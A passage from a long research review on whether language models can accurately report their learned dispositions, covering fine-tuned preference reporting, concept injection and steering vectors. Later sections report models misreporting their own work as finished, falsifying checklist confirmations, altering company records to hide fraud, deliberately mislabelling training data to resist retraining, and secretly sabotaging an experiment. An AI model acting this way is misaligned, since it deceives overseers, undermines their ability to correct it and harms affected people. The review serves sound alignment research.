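| Learned weights and the fine-tuned model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Common sense alone gave the untuned models almost no ability to estimate the weights. The fine-tuned models did much better, although they had seen no example reports. They had learned something about the weights from the choices alone and could report it in numbers.

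This is the strongest evidence against the argument from stereotype matching. A defender could reply that the model invented a Prometheus who enjoys noise and then described him, but a model that can do that doesn't have the predicted blind spot.

The reports were still far from complete, since a correlation of 0.54 means that the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the learned ones. Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on correct reports for some choosers, which raised the correlations for other choosers to about 0.75. This is close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in one of their studies of people choosing homes.

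The training also improved reports of preferences that nobody had planted. The team tested the models on 100 new choosers, for whom the models had to rely on their own ideas of preferences, such as what Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal. The correlation between the weights the models used and the weights they reported rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. The models had therefore learned to do more than recite planted facts, though part of the gain may come from practice at expressing preferences as numbers.

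It is less clear how far such training carries over to other kinds of question. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), small models learned to detect which changes to a prompt had influenced their decisions. On a different task, which required them to mention such influences in words, the models often gave a generic statement that the change had made no difference.

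Singh and colleagues point out that someone who observed enough of the fine-tuned model's choices could also estimate its weights, since that is how the researchers measured them. The experiment therefore does not show that the model knows something about itself that no outsider could find out. But if the model were matching stereotypes, its report should have failed whether or not an outsider could estimate the weights, and it did not fail.

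### When common sense stops working

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with open Qwen3 models ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how well each model's choices followed the intended weights and how faithful its reports were, meaning how closely the reported weights matched the learned ones.

Before fine-tuning, every model except the smallest reported its weights better than chance, and larger models did better. Atkinson and colleagues think common sense guided both the choices and the reports. An untuned model asked to choose for Prometheus will tend to pick the quiet hotel and, when asked, will say that Prometheus dislikes noise. The report is accurate, but any model with the same common sense could have written it, much as one assistant's generic self-description fits another assistant.

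Training on random preferences broke this link. Models of every size learned to choose according to these preferences, with correlations of about 0.9 between intended and learned weights, but their reports became less accurate. By the end of training, only the 32-billion-parameter model's reports had begun to regain accuracy.

The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with clearly negative correlations. Reports based only on common sense should average a correlation near zero, because random weights agree with common sense about as often as they oppose it. A negative correlation suggests that the reports did contain information about the learned preferences, but with the direction reversed, so a developer who believed one would have been worse off than with no report. Atkinson and colleagues cannot explain the negative correlations.

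The team then looked for better training settings for the largest model and compared two points in the best run:

| Checkpoint | Intended and learned weights | Learned and reported weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier checkpoint, the model already chose well but could report little about its preferences. Common sense no longer produced accurate reports, and whatever made the later reports accurate had not yet developed. A developer who questioned the model at this stage would have learned almost nothing about a firmly established disposition. By the later checkpoint, the reports were accurate, again without any training in reporting.

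The 0.83 figure is favourable because the team chose this run from 15 partly for the accuracy of its reports. The run also used much more data than Plunkett and colleagues did. If the checkpoint numbers count training steps, the model had trained on about 320 choices per chooser by the first checkpoint and 960 by the second, while GPT-4o had trained on only 50 different ones. A model like Qwen might therefore be unable to report a flaw it learned from a few dozen examples, even if the flaw affects its behaviour.

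Google's Gemma 4 models gave a similar result for size. Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 combinations of model and settings, and only runs with the 31-billion-parameter model combined good choices with accurate reports. In every other run that produced good choices, the correlation between learned and reported weights was 0.3 or lower. The timing result was different, since accurate reports either developed along with the choices or did not develop at all. A developer therefore cannot assume that a large model can describe a disposition it has learned well.

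These results come from models that had to answer immediately. When the largest Qwen model could reason first, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, without the early collapse. This was a single run, and Atkinson and colleagues do not explain the difference. The model may have tried out a few imaginary choices in its reasoning and inferred the weights from them, as an outside observer would. That would not be introspective access, but it could still give a developer a true answer.

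### Where the network stores a preference

A network processes text through a series of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If the middle layers produce the network's description of its preferences, a preference that enters the computation in a later layer can affect the network's choice but not the description.

Atkinson and colleagues found some evidence that this happens. Their adapters added weights to all 64 layers of the largest Qwen model. The researchers removed these weights from more and more layers to see where the model's behaviour changed. In the checkpoint with accurate reports, the change came five or six layers earlier than in the checkpoint with inaccurate reports. Training seemed to have moved the preferences to earlier layers, where the parts of the network that put things into words could use them.

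They tested the idea on the Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and 40 layers, which had failed to report its preferences when they trained all its layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate, and it still chose well. When they trained only later layers, the correlation between learned and reported weights was about zero or negative. Both methods train fewer parameters than training every layer does, but only the first improved the reports, so the size of the adapter cannot explain the improvement.

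This is hard to explain by stereotype matching alone. The same model learned the same preferences from the same kind of examples, so its behaviour resembled familiar characters equally in each case. Yet its reports ranged from fairly accurate to useless, depending on which layers the team trained.

Which layers the fine-tuning changed might also help explain why three of the models that Weckauff and colleagues trained on harmful data generated self-reports of misalignment and three did not. Perhaps the legal and security data changed later layers than the medical and financial data did. Removing the fine-tuning from one group of layers at a time would test this with fairly little compute.

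### Whether choice and report share a cause

A model can accurately report a preference even if the preference doesn't cause the report. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) describe how fine-tuning might change how a model chooses and, separately, store a statement such as "Prometheus likes noise", which the model recites when asked. The statement would be true, but the model would go on reciting it even if the preference disappeared.

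A report is grounded if it depends on the state it describes. In these experiments, a grounded report would have the same cause as the choice, a single stored preference. Training causes both regardless, so the question is whether they also share a cause inside the network when the model answers.

The difference matters most when behaviour changes, because further training that alters the preference would also alter a grounded report but could leave a separately stored statement outdated. This may have happened to the realigned trivia models of Vaugrante and colleagues, whose self-ratings improved much more than their behaviour did. Morris and Plunkett add that stored self-knowledge may fail in unfamiliar situations, because training cannot provide a statement for every situation.

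To look for a shared cause, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of small adapters. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new chooser's preferences from the same data, but one was built on the earlier checkpoint of the large Qwen model and the other on the later checkpoint. All 64 adapters made good choices, but only those built on the later checkpoint gave accurate reports.

The team then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the model's choices and to its reports. If the model uses the same stored preference for both, the two patterns of contribution should be similar. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.16 to 0.36).

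The layers involved fit the explanation based on location. Layer 38 contributed most to the reports in both the accurate and inaccurate models. It also contributed most to the accurate models' choices, but layer 49 contributed most to the inaccurate models' choices. Much of what drove the inaccurate models' choices therefore entered the computation after the layer that contributed most to their reports.

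These scores are estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues also tested the effect directly. They kept only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task remained. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to reach the same share of the full effect. This is good evidence that these models used many of the same weights to choose and to report.

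However, every accurate adapter was built on the later checkpoint and every inaccurate one on the earlier. The 32 pairs therefore compare only two underlying models, and other differences between those models could have contributed to the result. Atkinson and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing 100 choosers within the earlier checkpoint. The correlation between a chooser's similarity score and the accuracy of the report was only 0.20 in that comparison, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero.

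Developers also cannot yet use the method to decide whether to trust a particular model. The two groups' scores overlapped, and a low score is only weak evidence against a report, because an ungrounded report could still be correct.

Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether models' self-reports are grounded in the behaviour or internal signals they describe. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), models trained on explanations of a fixed behaviour described their own current behaviour more accurately than the fixed one. Models that were only reciting those explanations should have done the opposite. But in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), researchers had to alter signals inside the network during training to make models' reports of those signals depend on them more reliably. The improvement did not extend to neurons or layers left out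 of the training.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* holds that models need privileged access to their own internals to report a learned tendency such as a taste for risk. Singh and colleagues think stored self-knowledge could explain Plunkett and colleagues' results just as well, and Plunkett and colleagues leave the question open. A developer looking for a hidden flaw could use either kind of report, but would have to be more careful with reports from stored self-knowledge after any further training.

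### From hotel preferences to misaligned goals

The weights in these experiments belong to characters. A model that says Prometheus likes noisy hotels may have learned a fact about Prometheus, much as it knows that Sherlock Holmes plays the violin, and nothing about itself. Plunkett and colleagues used characters partly because post-training may have taught the models to deny having preferences. They have since found similar results in versions of the experiments where the model chooses for itself, so the ability does not depend on having a character to describe.

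The standard self-description of an AI assistant also doesn't cover room sizes, so a model has no reason to repeat it when asked about hotels. But questions about honesty or harm have stock answers, so a model might report an odd preference about hotels accurately and still give the stock answer when asked whether it deceives its users. No one trained the models to hide their preference weights, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues trained theirs to hide planted flaws.

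The question also listed the five attributes, so the model only had to give each a number. The purchasing assistant that favours suppliers with an even number of letters in their names could accurately report how heavily it weights price, quality and delivery time without revealing the flaw. An auditor would have to think of asking about the letters, and by then would already have found most of the problem.

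Models do much worse when nobody names the attribute. *Do models say what they learn*, a preliminary study, used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to approve loans for Canadians and reject them for Americans. The model followed this rule in about 99.5% of new cases, but the reasoning it wrote before each decision never gave nationality as a reason. For two applicants who differed only in nationality, it called a small gap between income and expenses unimportant for the Canadian and approved the loan, but rejected the American, who had the same gap.

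Nobody asked this model directly how much nationality counted, and it might have been able to report this if asked. It was also smaller than the Qwen and Gemma models that reported their preferences accurately. The study still shows that a model's account of its reasons can omit the only attribute that matters, even one as familiar as nationality.

*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* describes a more direct test that uses open-ended questions. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on several tasks, including an invented board game in which a piece can capture only when it moves from certain squares. Both models got better at the game, but when asked about the rules or their moves, they usually made up false explanations. In a version that let the models reason before each move, gpt-oss-20b learned to play but still said it did not know the rules.

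In another task, the models had to look up two numbers in a table and combine them by an unstated rule. When the rule was addition, a trained model often stated it correctly, but it had guessed addition about as often before the training. Without that comparison, a correct guess based on common sense would have looked like self-knowledge.

A reader of the study suggested that preferences may be easier to report than rules because a model might learn a preference as a trait of the character it plays, but learn the rule of an odd game as a pattern-matching habit separate from that character. If so, a weaker form of the stereotype argument would still hold, in which models could describe any disposition a person could have, however unusual, but would miss habits that make no sense as part of a character. The researchers suggest another possible reason the models failed to report rules. The models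 learned each task so narrowly that they often did worse when it changed slightly, and this may have made it harder for them to describe what they were doing.

A high correlation can also hide the flaw a developer cares about. Suppose a loan adviser gives interest a weight of −100, fees −80, flexibility 60, speed 30 and its own company's commission 70. If it reports the first four weights exactly and claims a weight of 0 for commission, the correlation between its report and its behaviour is still 0.92. The adviser could produce that report using only common sense about what a good adviser wants. An auditor would do better to ask about commission by name and check the answer against the adviser's choices.

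## Whether a report needs a concept the network already has

The hotel preferences were arbitrary, but they involved familiar concepts. A language model has read about noise and room size many times before anyone fine-tunes it to like one and dislike the other. This suggests a position between stereotype matching and full introspective access. To report what it has learned to do, a model may not need to match itself to a character, but it may still need a concept of the learned behavior.

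### One vector for the habit and its description

The best evidence for this comes from research on out-of-context reasoning, in which a fine-tuned model applies what its training examples imply to situations that look nothing like them. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on invented scenarios that each offered a risky and a safe option. Some versions learned to always pick the risky option and others the safe one, although no example labelled the options as risky or safe. The researchers then tested whether each version could say which kind of option it tended to choose, and the models did well.

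An adapter can in principle do something different to every piece of text. To see what theirs did, the team trained adapters on a single layer and recorded what the best one added to the network's activity. They looked at twenty points in a training example and twenty in an unrelated passage about Nelson chasing the French fleet. Almost all the additions lay along the same line, so the adapter was behaving much like a steering vector:

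new activity = old activity + strength × vector

Steering vectors that the team trained from scratch, without any adapter, worked at least as well.

To find out what the vector stood for, the researchers checked which words it would promote if it passed straight to the network's output. For a model trained to choose safely, the top ten words included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and words for "reduce" or "less" in Chinese, Japanese and Kannada. "Clarinet" was also in the top ten and scored about the same as "cautious", so a single list is weak evidence. But the vectors from many nearby layers also promoted words about risk or safety.

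Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that the network already represents caution before fine-tuning and uses this representation in many computations. Training on safe choices strengthens it. The model then picks the guaranteed payment over the lottery and calls itself safe when asked, because both answers draw on the same concept. It can do this without drawing on a cautious fictional character or examining its own choices. The self-report still depends on the disposition, since removing the vector that represents caution would remove both.

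The researchers call this hypothesis fuzzy, and some of their other results fit it poorly. In two other tasks, the model had to work out which real city a codename stood for from its distances to other cities, or work out a mathematical function from examples of its outputs. Steering vectors worked on these tasks too, but the words they promoted made no sense. The vector for Tokyo promoted "teger", "URI" and "engender". Retraining on the same function with a different random seed also gave a noticeably different vector. If training simply strengthened an existing concept, it should have found roughly the same direction each time.

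Having the relevant concept also doesn't guarantee an accurate report. Gemma had a concept of Tokyo, but when the researchers trained adapters on all its layers, it almost never identified the city. Some adapters on a single middle layer did better, perhaps because they were less able to memorise the examples. The result depends on which layers the training changes, as it did with the hotel preferences.

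### A habit that needs a trigger

The same team trained Gemma to make risky choices when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safe choices otherwise. The model followed this rule almost perfectly in new cases. But when asked whether it had such a conditional habit, it did worse than the original model, which had no habit to report. The earlier study that introduced the task got better results, so the failure may be specific to this model or training method.

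Here too, the researchers could produce the behaviour with a single vector, which they added whether or not the trigger was present. This is puzzling because adding the same vector every time would seem to have the same effect every time. They tentatively explain the difference through attention, the mechanism by which a network draws information from earlier words. The vector may cause attention to pick up information that the trigger happens to supply, and that information then makes risky behaviour more likely. This explanation is supported by the fact that the trigger stopped working when the researchers restored the original model's attention queries, which determine what information attention picks up.

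If the explanation is right, the push towards risk is absent from the network's activity whenever a question lacks the trigger. A coding assistant that sabotages one customer's work could have a good concept of sabotage and still sincerely deny being a saboteur, because nothing in the question activates the habit. Asking in many contexts would help only if one of them mentioned the customer.

### Insecure code and a word game

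Risk is an easy case, since "risky" is a common word for a common trait. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen et al., 2025) extended the analysis to insecure code and to a game called Make Me Say, in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting user to say a target word, "ring" or "spring", without saying it first. The researchers then asked the models, for example, whether they wrote secure or insecure code, or which of ten words they wanted the user to say.

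They compared a large adapter on every layer with the smallest possible adapter on one layer, and with a single trained steering vector. The table gives the share of answers that they classified as self-aware:

| Trained behaviour | Large adapter | Smallest adapter | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky economic choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Getting users to say "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
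| Getting users to say "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

Manipulating a user resembles what fictional villains do, but the goal of getting the user to say "spring" does not. The code models also reported their actual flaw rather than a plan for world domination, though the question offered only "secure" and "insecure" as answers, so they had little chance to say anything else.

As a baseline, models also answered the risk questions with the code vector in place and the code questions with the risk vector. Only 10% to 22% of those answers counted as self-aware, so the high scores for risk and code did not come from simply disturbing the network. The paper reports no such comparison for the word game, and one of the game's questions includes the word "ring".

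The risk and code vectors had almost nothing in common, with cosine similarities from −0.27 to 0.19, and removing the shared part from the risk vectors hardly affected the reports of risk. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that models may take on separate "self-aware personas" in different contexts. Risk and insecure code may also simply be different concepts, each with its own vector. In either case, a model's accurate report of one flaw gives little assurance that it would report another.

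Alternatively, the vector may just make certain words more likely. A vector that promotes "ring" could lead a model to pick "ring" from any list, whatever the question. The answer would then be correct even though the model was not reporting its aims. To check this, researchers could ask which word the model wants the user to avoid. If the model still picks "ring", the earlier answer should not count as a self-report.

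### What the account predicts

If self-reports depend on concepts the network already has, they should miss less misalignment than they would if they depended on matching a stereotype. A model should be able to report flattery, reckless investment advice or insecure code whether or not a villain is known for it. It can also report a disposition that combines ordinary concepts in an odd way, as the hotel preferences showed. Reports should fail when the network has no concept that covers the disposition, or when the concept becomes active only in rare conditions.

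The purchasing assistant that favours suppliers with an even number of letters in their names is a difficult case. The network has concepts of letters and even numbers and could combine them to describe the habit, but fine-tuning might produce the habit without using those concepts. Language models process names in chunks of several letters, so training might instead attach a small bonus or penalty to each of several hundred common chunks.

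The account could easily become impossible to refute, because anyone can explain a failed report by saying the concept must have been missing. To avoid this, researchers would have to look for the concept before fine-tuning. They could describe a habit to the original model, extract a vector from its activity and see whether adding the vector produces the habit. If the account is right, models fine-tuned on examples alone should mostly be able to report the habits that pass this test and mostly fail to report the others.

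The simple explanation that harmful behaviour and self-assessment share a single concept is less convincing because Weckauff and colleagues found nearly unrelated directions for the two. It could still be right, since one added vector can have different effects on different kinds of answer.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

Fine-tuning experiments can't easily distinguish a model that recognises something about its own state from one whose answer is merely biased towards a word. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic designed the experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* to separate the two. They use concept injection, which Lederman and Mahowald later applied to Qwen.

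To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activity just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts, added the vector to its activity, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. A bread vector can directly push a model to say "bread" but has no obvious connection to the word "yes". If the model correctly says yes before mentioning bread, it has probably registered something about its own state.

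At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. Without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". The results depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of positive answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested introspection.

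Random vectors, which stand for no particular concept, were much harder to notice. Even at a far greater strength, Opus 4.1 reported them in only 9 of 100 trials. In those trials, it said the thought was about things like mirrors, water or Pennsylvania, with no discernible pattern. Lindsey suspects it was making these topics up.

### Noticing and naming

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. Some later-layer features, which they call gates, push the model to answer "No" by default. An injected concept activates many features in earlier layers, each of which responds weakly to changes in a particular direction. Together they suppress the gates, so the model can answer "Yes".

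When the team then reset the gates to their level without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. To measure naming separately, they made the model start its reply by claiming to have detected a thought, so that it only had to say what the thought was about. Naming accuracy fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detecting an injection and naming its content therefore seem to rely on largely different parts of the network.

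A model may also deny an injection that its network has registered. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction that makes the model refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. They suspect that learning to refuse also teaches models to deny having thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar effect in their two large models. When a model failed to report an injection, the odds of "yes" against "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than normal in its middle layers, but later layers lowered them again.

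Lederman and Mahowald's other experiments suggest that models identify the content of the thought after detecting that something has changed, which would explain why Qwen so often guessed "apple". In one experiment, they stopped the injection at the end of the question instead of continuing it through the reply. Qwen detected the injection about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in later layers.

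Wrong guesses also came sooner, about 12 words into the reply. Correct guesses took about 43 words for injections in one of the middle layers. A bread vector makes a model more likely to mention bread as it keeps writing, so a correct guess may show only that the vector eventually affected its choice of words.

In another experiment, the researchers had Qwen say the concept's name, such as "Bread," just before they asked about injected thoughts. This raised its correct naming rate by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. Without an injection, the same hint caused no false alarms. Qwen seems to use whatever clues are available to identify a change it has already noticed.

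But the content of a thought may affect whether the model notices it, even if the model cannot tell what the thought is about. In Gemma, detection rates ranged from 97% for trees to 0% for monuments. Macar and colleagues also found that concepts the network could easily put into words tended to resemble the ones it detected. A goal that is hard to put into words might therefore also be harder for the model to notice.

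### Whether the model is detecting its own state

Some apparent detections of injected concepts come from a general tendency to say yes. *Introspection or entropy* reports that injecting a concept also makes models more likely to say yes to questions such as whether the Earth is flat. In the small open models tested in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), injection shifted answers towards "yes" by almost the same amount for questions about injected thoughts as for unrelated factual questions, across 40 combinations of layer and strength.

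The evidence from larger models is better but uneven. Lindsey found no such shift in Claude, and Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of it on simple factual questions. At many layers, however, Qwen was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no effect in one of the two models where Lederman and Mahowald found one. The result depends on details such as the prompt, the layer and the strength of the injection.

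Another possibility, raised in a discussion of the article by Morris and Plunkett, is that the vector makes the model inclined to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought lets it do so. To test this, Lindsey told the model that if it detected nothing, it could talk about any concept it liked. It still detected the injection in 18% of trials. When Macar and colleagues used a prompt that penalised the model for mentioning any concept, their models still detected injections without false alarms.

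Singh and colleagues point out that in Lindsey's experiment, only the trials with an injection had anything unusual about them, so the models may be detecting that something is unusual rather than detecting the injection itself. The team therefore added trials in which they left the network's activity alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed Lindsey's original test, often reported an injected thought in these trials too.

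The researchers then asked the models to choose whether there had been an injection, a manipulated prompt or no intervention. Llama performed close to chance, and Qwen usually chose no intervention. Singh and colleagues conclude that success on the original test may come from sensitivity to anything irregular. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever activity passed a threshold, and it would often be right without representing anything about itself. The researchers do not claim that models cannot introspect, and they expect that training could teach models to tell the two interventions apart.

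Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, designed a task to address such objections. The model reads ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must answer immediately with the label of the affected word or "none", so a bias towards "yes" can't help it and it has no earlier words of its own to draw on.

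| Model | Found the affected word | Correctly answered "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten words would give 10% accuracy. Accuracy fell below that when the researchers injected random vectors of the same size, so the models were not simply responding to the size of the disturbance. Accuracy was also low when the researchers replaced one of the words in the text with the concept's name, without injecting anything.

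This is good evidence that a model can report where a change occurred in its activity, at least for some concepts. The team used the 300 concepts that worked best in preliminary trials, so the figures come from favourable cases. They also did not include a prompt like the one that fooled Singh and colleagues' models. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly in one's own activity is a form of introspection if the report depends on the anomaly and is not a direct translation of it into words.

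That dispute matters less to an auditor than whether the same ability extends to learned goals. A detector that responded to any irregularity would be useful if it also responded to hidden goals. But it would respond to strange prompts too, so an auditor would have to word questions plainly and ask the unmodified model the same questions.

### The part of a concept that a model can report

A network can use information that it cannot report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they found the direction in the model's activity that, averaged over a thousand texts, makes the word more likely to appear now or later. They then split each concept's vector into a part built from a few of these word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for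 only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance.

Researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and replaced the concept with another before it answered. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they replaced only the part linked to words, and in 5% when they replaced only the rest, though they made both changes equally large. The method partly guarantees this difference, because the researchers selected directions for their effect on words and then tested whether the model said the word.

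Another experiment is more informative because it also tests behaviour. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its word-linked representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked, Claude said the passage was in French, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Its description didn't match its behaviour because the two relied on different representations of the same fact. A learned disposition could similarly affect what a model does without reaching the part of its activity that it uses for reports.

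Information can move into the reportable part when a task requires it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache give the example of a model that tracks the number of characters in a line to determine when the line should end. The count is normally missing from the reportable part but appears there when the model has to use it explicitly. Asking about a specific habit might therefore give an auditor information that a general question about the model's values would not.

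The method has also detected misalignment that familiar words can describe. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a model trained in a way that led it to write subtly sabotaged code. When the model began replying to ordinary coding requests, the words active inside it included "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud". The result for the even-letter purchasing assistant is harder to predict, because the method mainly detects concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary.

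### What a model might say about a novel goal

Suppose the purchasing assistant can detect that something about its goals is unusual but can't identify what. If an auditor asks whether it has a hidden goal, it says yes. If the auditor then asks what the goal is, it has to guess. When Qwen had to guess what an injected thought was, it usually said "apple". A model guessing at its hidden goal may well draw on stories about AI, as when the model trained to exploit reward models falsely confessed to planning world conquest.

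In that case, the model would be using the stereotype only to describe what it had detected, so the auditor should not dismiss the "yes" just because the description is wrong.

Judging by the hint experiment, giving the assistant a list of possible goals could help it name the right one. But an assistant that is guessing may accept any goal the auditor offers, so the list should include some that nobody believes it has. Even then, the list would help only if it included the right answer.

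It is also doubtful that the assistant would notice anything. Models rarely noticed random vectors, and a goal for which the network has no concept might resemble a random vector more than it resembles the vector for "bread". If so, the assistant would fail at both steps and sincerely report that nothing was unusual.

A learned goal might also seem normal to the model. In another experiment, Lindsey forced Claude to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" into Claude's activity before the answer, Claude more often said it had meant the word and invented a reason for it. Claude seemed to judge whether it had meant the answer by checking its earlier state, which Lindsey had altered.

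*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) found a similar failure in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. An intervention changed how the models represented the user's request, and they confidently reasoned about the wrong request without noticing. The paper argues that a model cannot recognise a thought as foreign when the change affects what it would compare the thought with. More capable models may do better, but training can change what a model compares its thoughts with in every conversation, not just in one as these interventions did.

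*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* cautions more generally that a model that can notice one kind of internal event may not be able to notice others. Ordinary training does not obviously require a general ability to introspect, so a model's success at detecting injected words does not imply that it can detect its learned goals.

Researchers could use the risk-taking Gemma models to test whether the ability carries over. These models' single-layer adapters added nearly the same vector at every point in the text, which is very close to continuous concept injection. Researchers could ask such a model whether it detects an injected thought and measure whether the gates respond, then repeat the test on a model that learned the same habit through changes to all its layers. If only the single-layer model detected something, the later layers of the other model had probably adapted to the habit,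 and detecting an injected concept would be a poor guide to detecting a goal learned in ordinary training.

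## What misalignment without a villain looks like

Researchers planted most of the flaws described so far, and the purchasing assistant that favours even-numbered names is invented. Recent models also have flaws that nobody planted, and few of these resemble an evil AI in a story. For each one, we can ask whether it fits a familiar character and what the model would say if asked about it.

A model may fail to report a flaw because it has no ready concept for it, because it sees nothing wrong with the behaviour, or because the flaw appears only in situations it cannot foresee. There are real examples close to each of these cases, and another that fits none of them.

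### Drives without a name

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) reports that when a researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long, difficult tasks, the models often skipped the harder parts, said they had finished, and played down what had gone wrong. One model ran a script to set up new computers, got error messages showing that the script had failed, and reported that the job was done.

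The account calls this tendency apparent-success-seeking, which means making work look good whether or not it is. Most of the behaviour seems to come from a "kludge" of habits that earned high scores in training, on tasks where graders could not easily check the work. The account does not find a coherent goal or deliberate sabotage behind it.

The conduct is familiar, like that of a contractor who says the roof is finished and hopes nobody checks. The motive is harder to describe because ordinary language has no word for a loose collection of habits that a grader once rewarded.

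When the researcher asked "did you complete the full instructions?", the models typically admitted at once that they had not. The account does not mention anyone asking them whether they were misaligned. They would have had little reason to say yes, since overselling one's work, like overpraising essays in the earlier odds calculation, barely resembles what fictional villains do.

The models' explanations were less useful than their admissions. One model stopped early, citing a deadline that did not exist, and when questioned said it had been looking for an excuse. Redwood Research doubts this answer was much more informative than the opinion of another AI that had read the same transcript.

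Models did not always answer specific questions truthfully either. The researcher sometimes required a model to confirm in writing that it had completed a checklist before it could stop, and some of these confirmations were false. An auditor should probably trust an answer less when giving it allows the model to stop working.

This is mostly one person's experience with unusually hard tasks, and newer models have replaced both models involved. The researcher gave a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on comparable tasks, but expected it to persist on work that even experts find hard to check.

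### Harm that seems acceptable

A model can have an adequate concept for what it is doing and still not identify anything to report. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tests models in simulated companies. In one scenario, a founder who was closing his startup wanted to hide from investors that he had paid himself $35,000. GPT-5.5 sent the investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, explained the shortfall without mentioning the payment, and removed the payment from the company's records. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes to imply that the board had approved the payment.

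GPT-5.5 altered company records in 13 of 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 in all 20 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. In the run described above, GPT-5.5 never mentioned fraud. In other runs it recognised the fraud and refused to help, or warned the investors without telling the founder. It therefore understood what fraud was but did not always apply the concept. Crooked accountants are familiar from fiction, but a model that thinks it is tidying a spreadsheet will not recognise itself as one. It could probably say which line it had deleted, but an auditor would have to work out why the deletion mattered.

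In another experiment, the models knowingly gave wrong answers. Lynch and colleagues asked them to label transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to help run a mass-surveillance system. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time and Opus 4.8 did so 74.4%. When told that developers would instead train against whatever the models labelled "compliant", the rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%.

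Some models explained their motive in their reasoning. One wrote that the true label would push future models toward "blindly obeying operators". This is the role of a hero, like an official who falsifies a form to protect innocent people. A model in that role can sincerely call itself aligned, and might even count the false label in its favour. It would be more revealing to ask whether it would mislabel data to prevent a use it objected to than to ask whether it is aligned. One model that had mislabelled transcripts in a related test later acknowledged the mistake.

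A model may also call itself misaligned for tactical reasons. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled an experiment it objected to. After a colleague found out, it planned to admit to being "a misaligned agent" because the resulting investigation would stop the experiment. The admission was true by most people's standards, but someone who took it as a frank account of Gemini's motives would have missed that it served the same aim as the sabotage.

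These are striking cases from a search for failures, and the researchers developed the scenarios by testing them on particular models. Such behaviour recurs in these settings, but the rates are a poor guide to how often it happens elsewhere or which company's models are worst.

### Situations the model does not foresee

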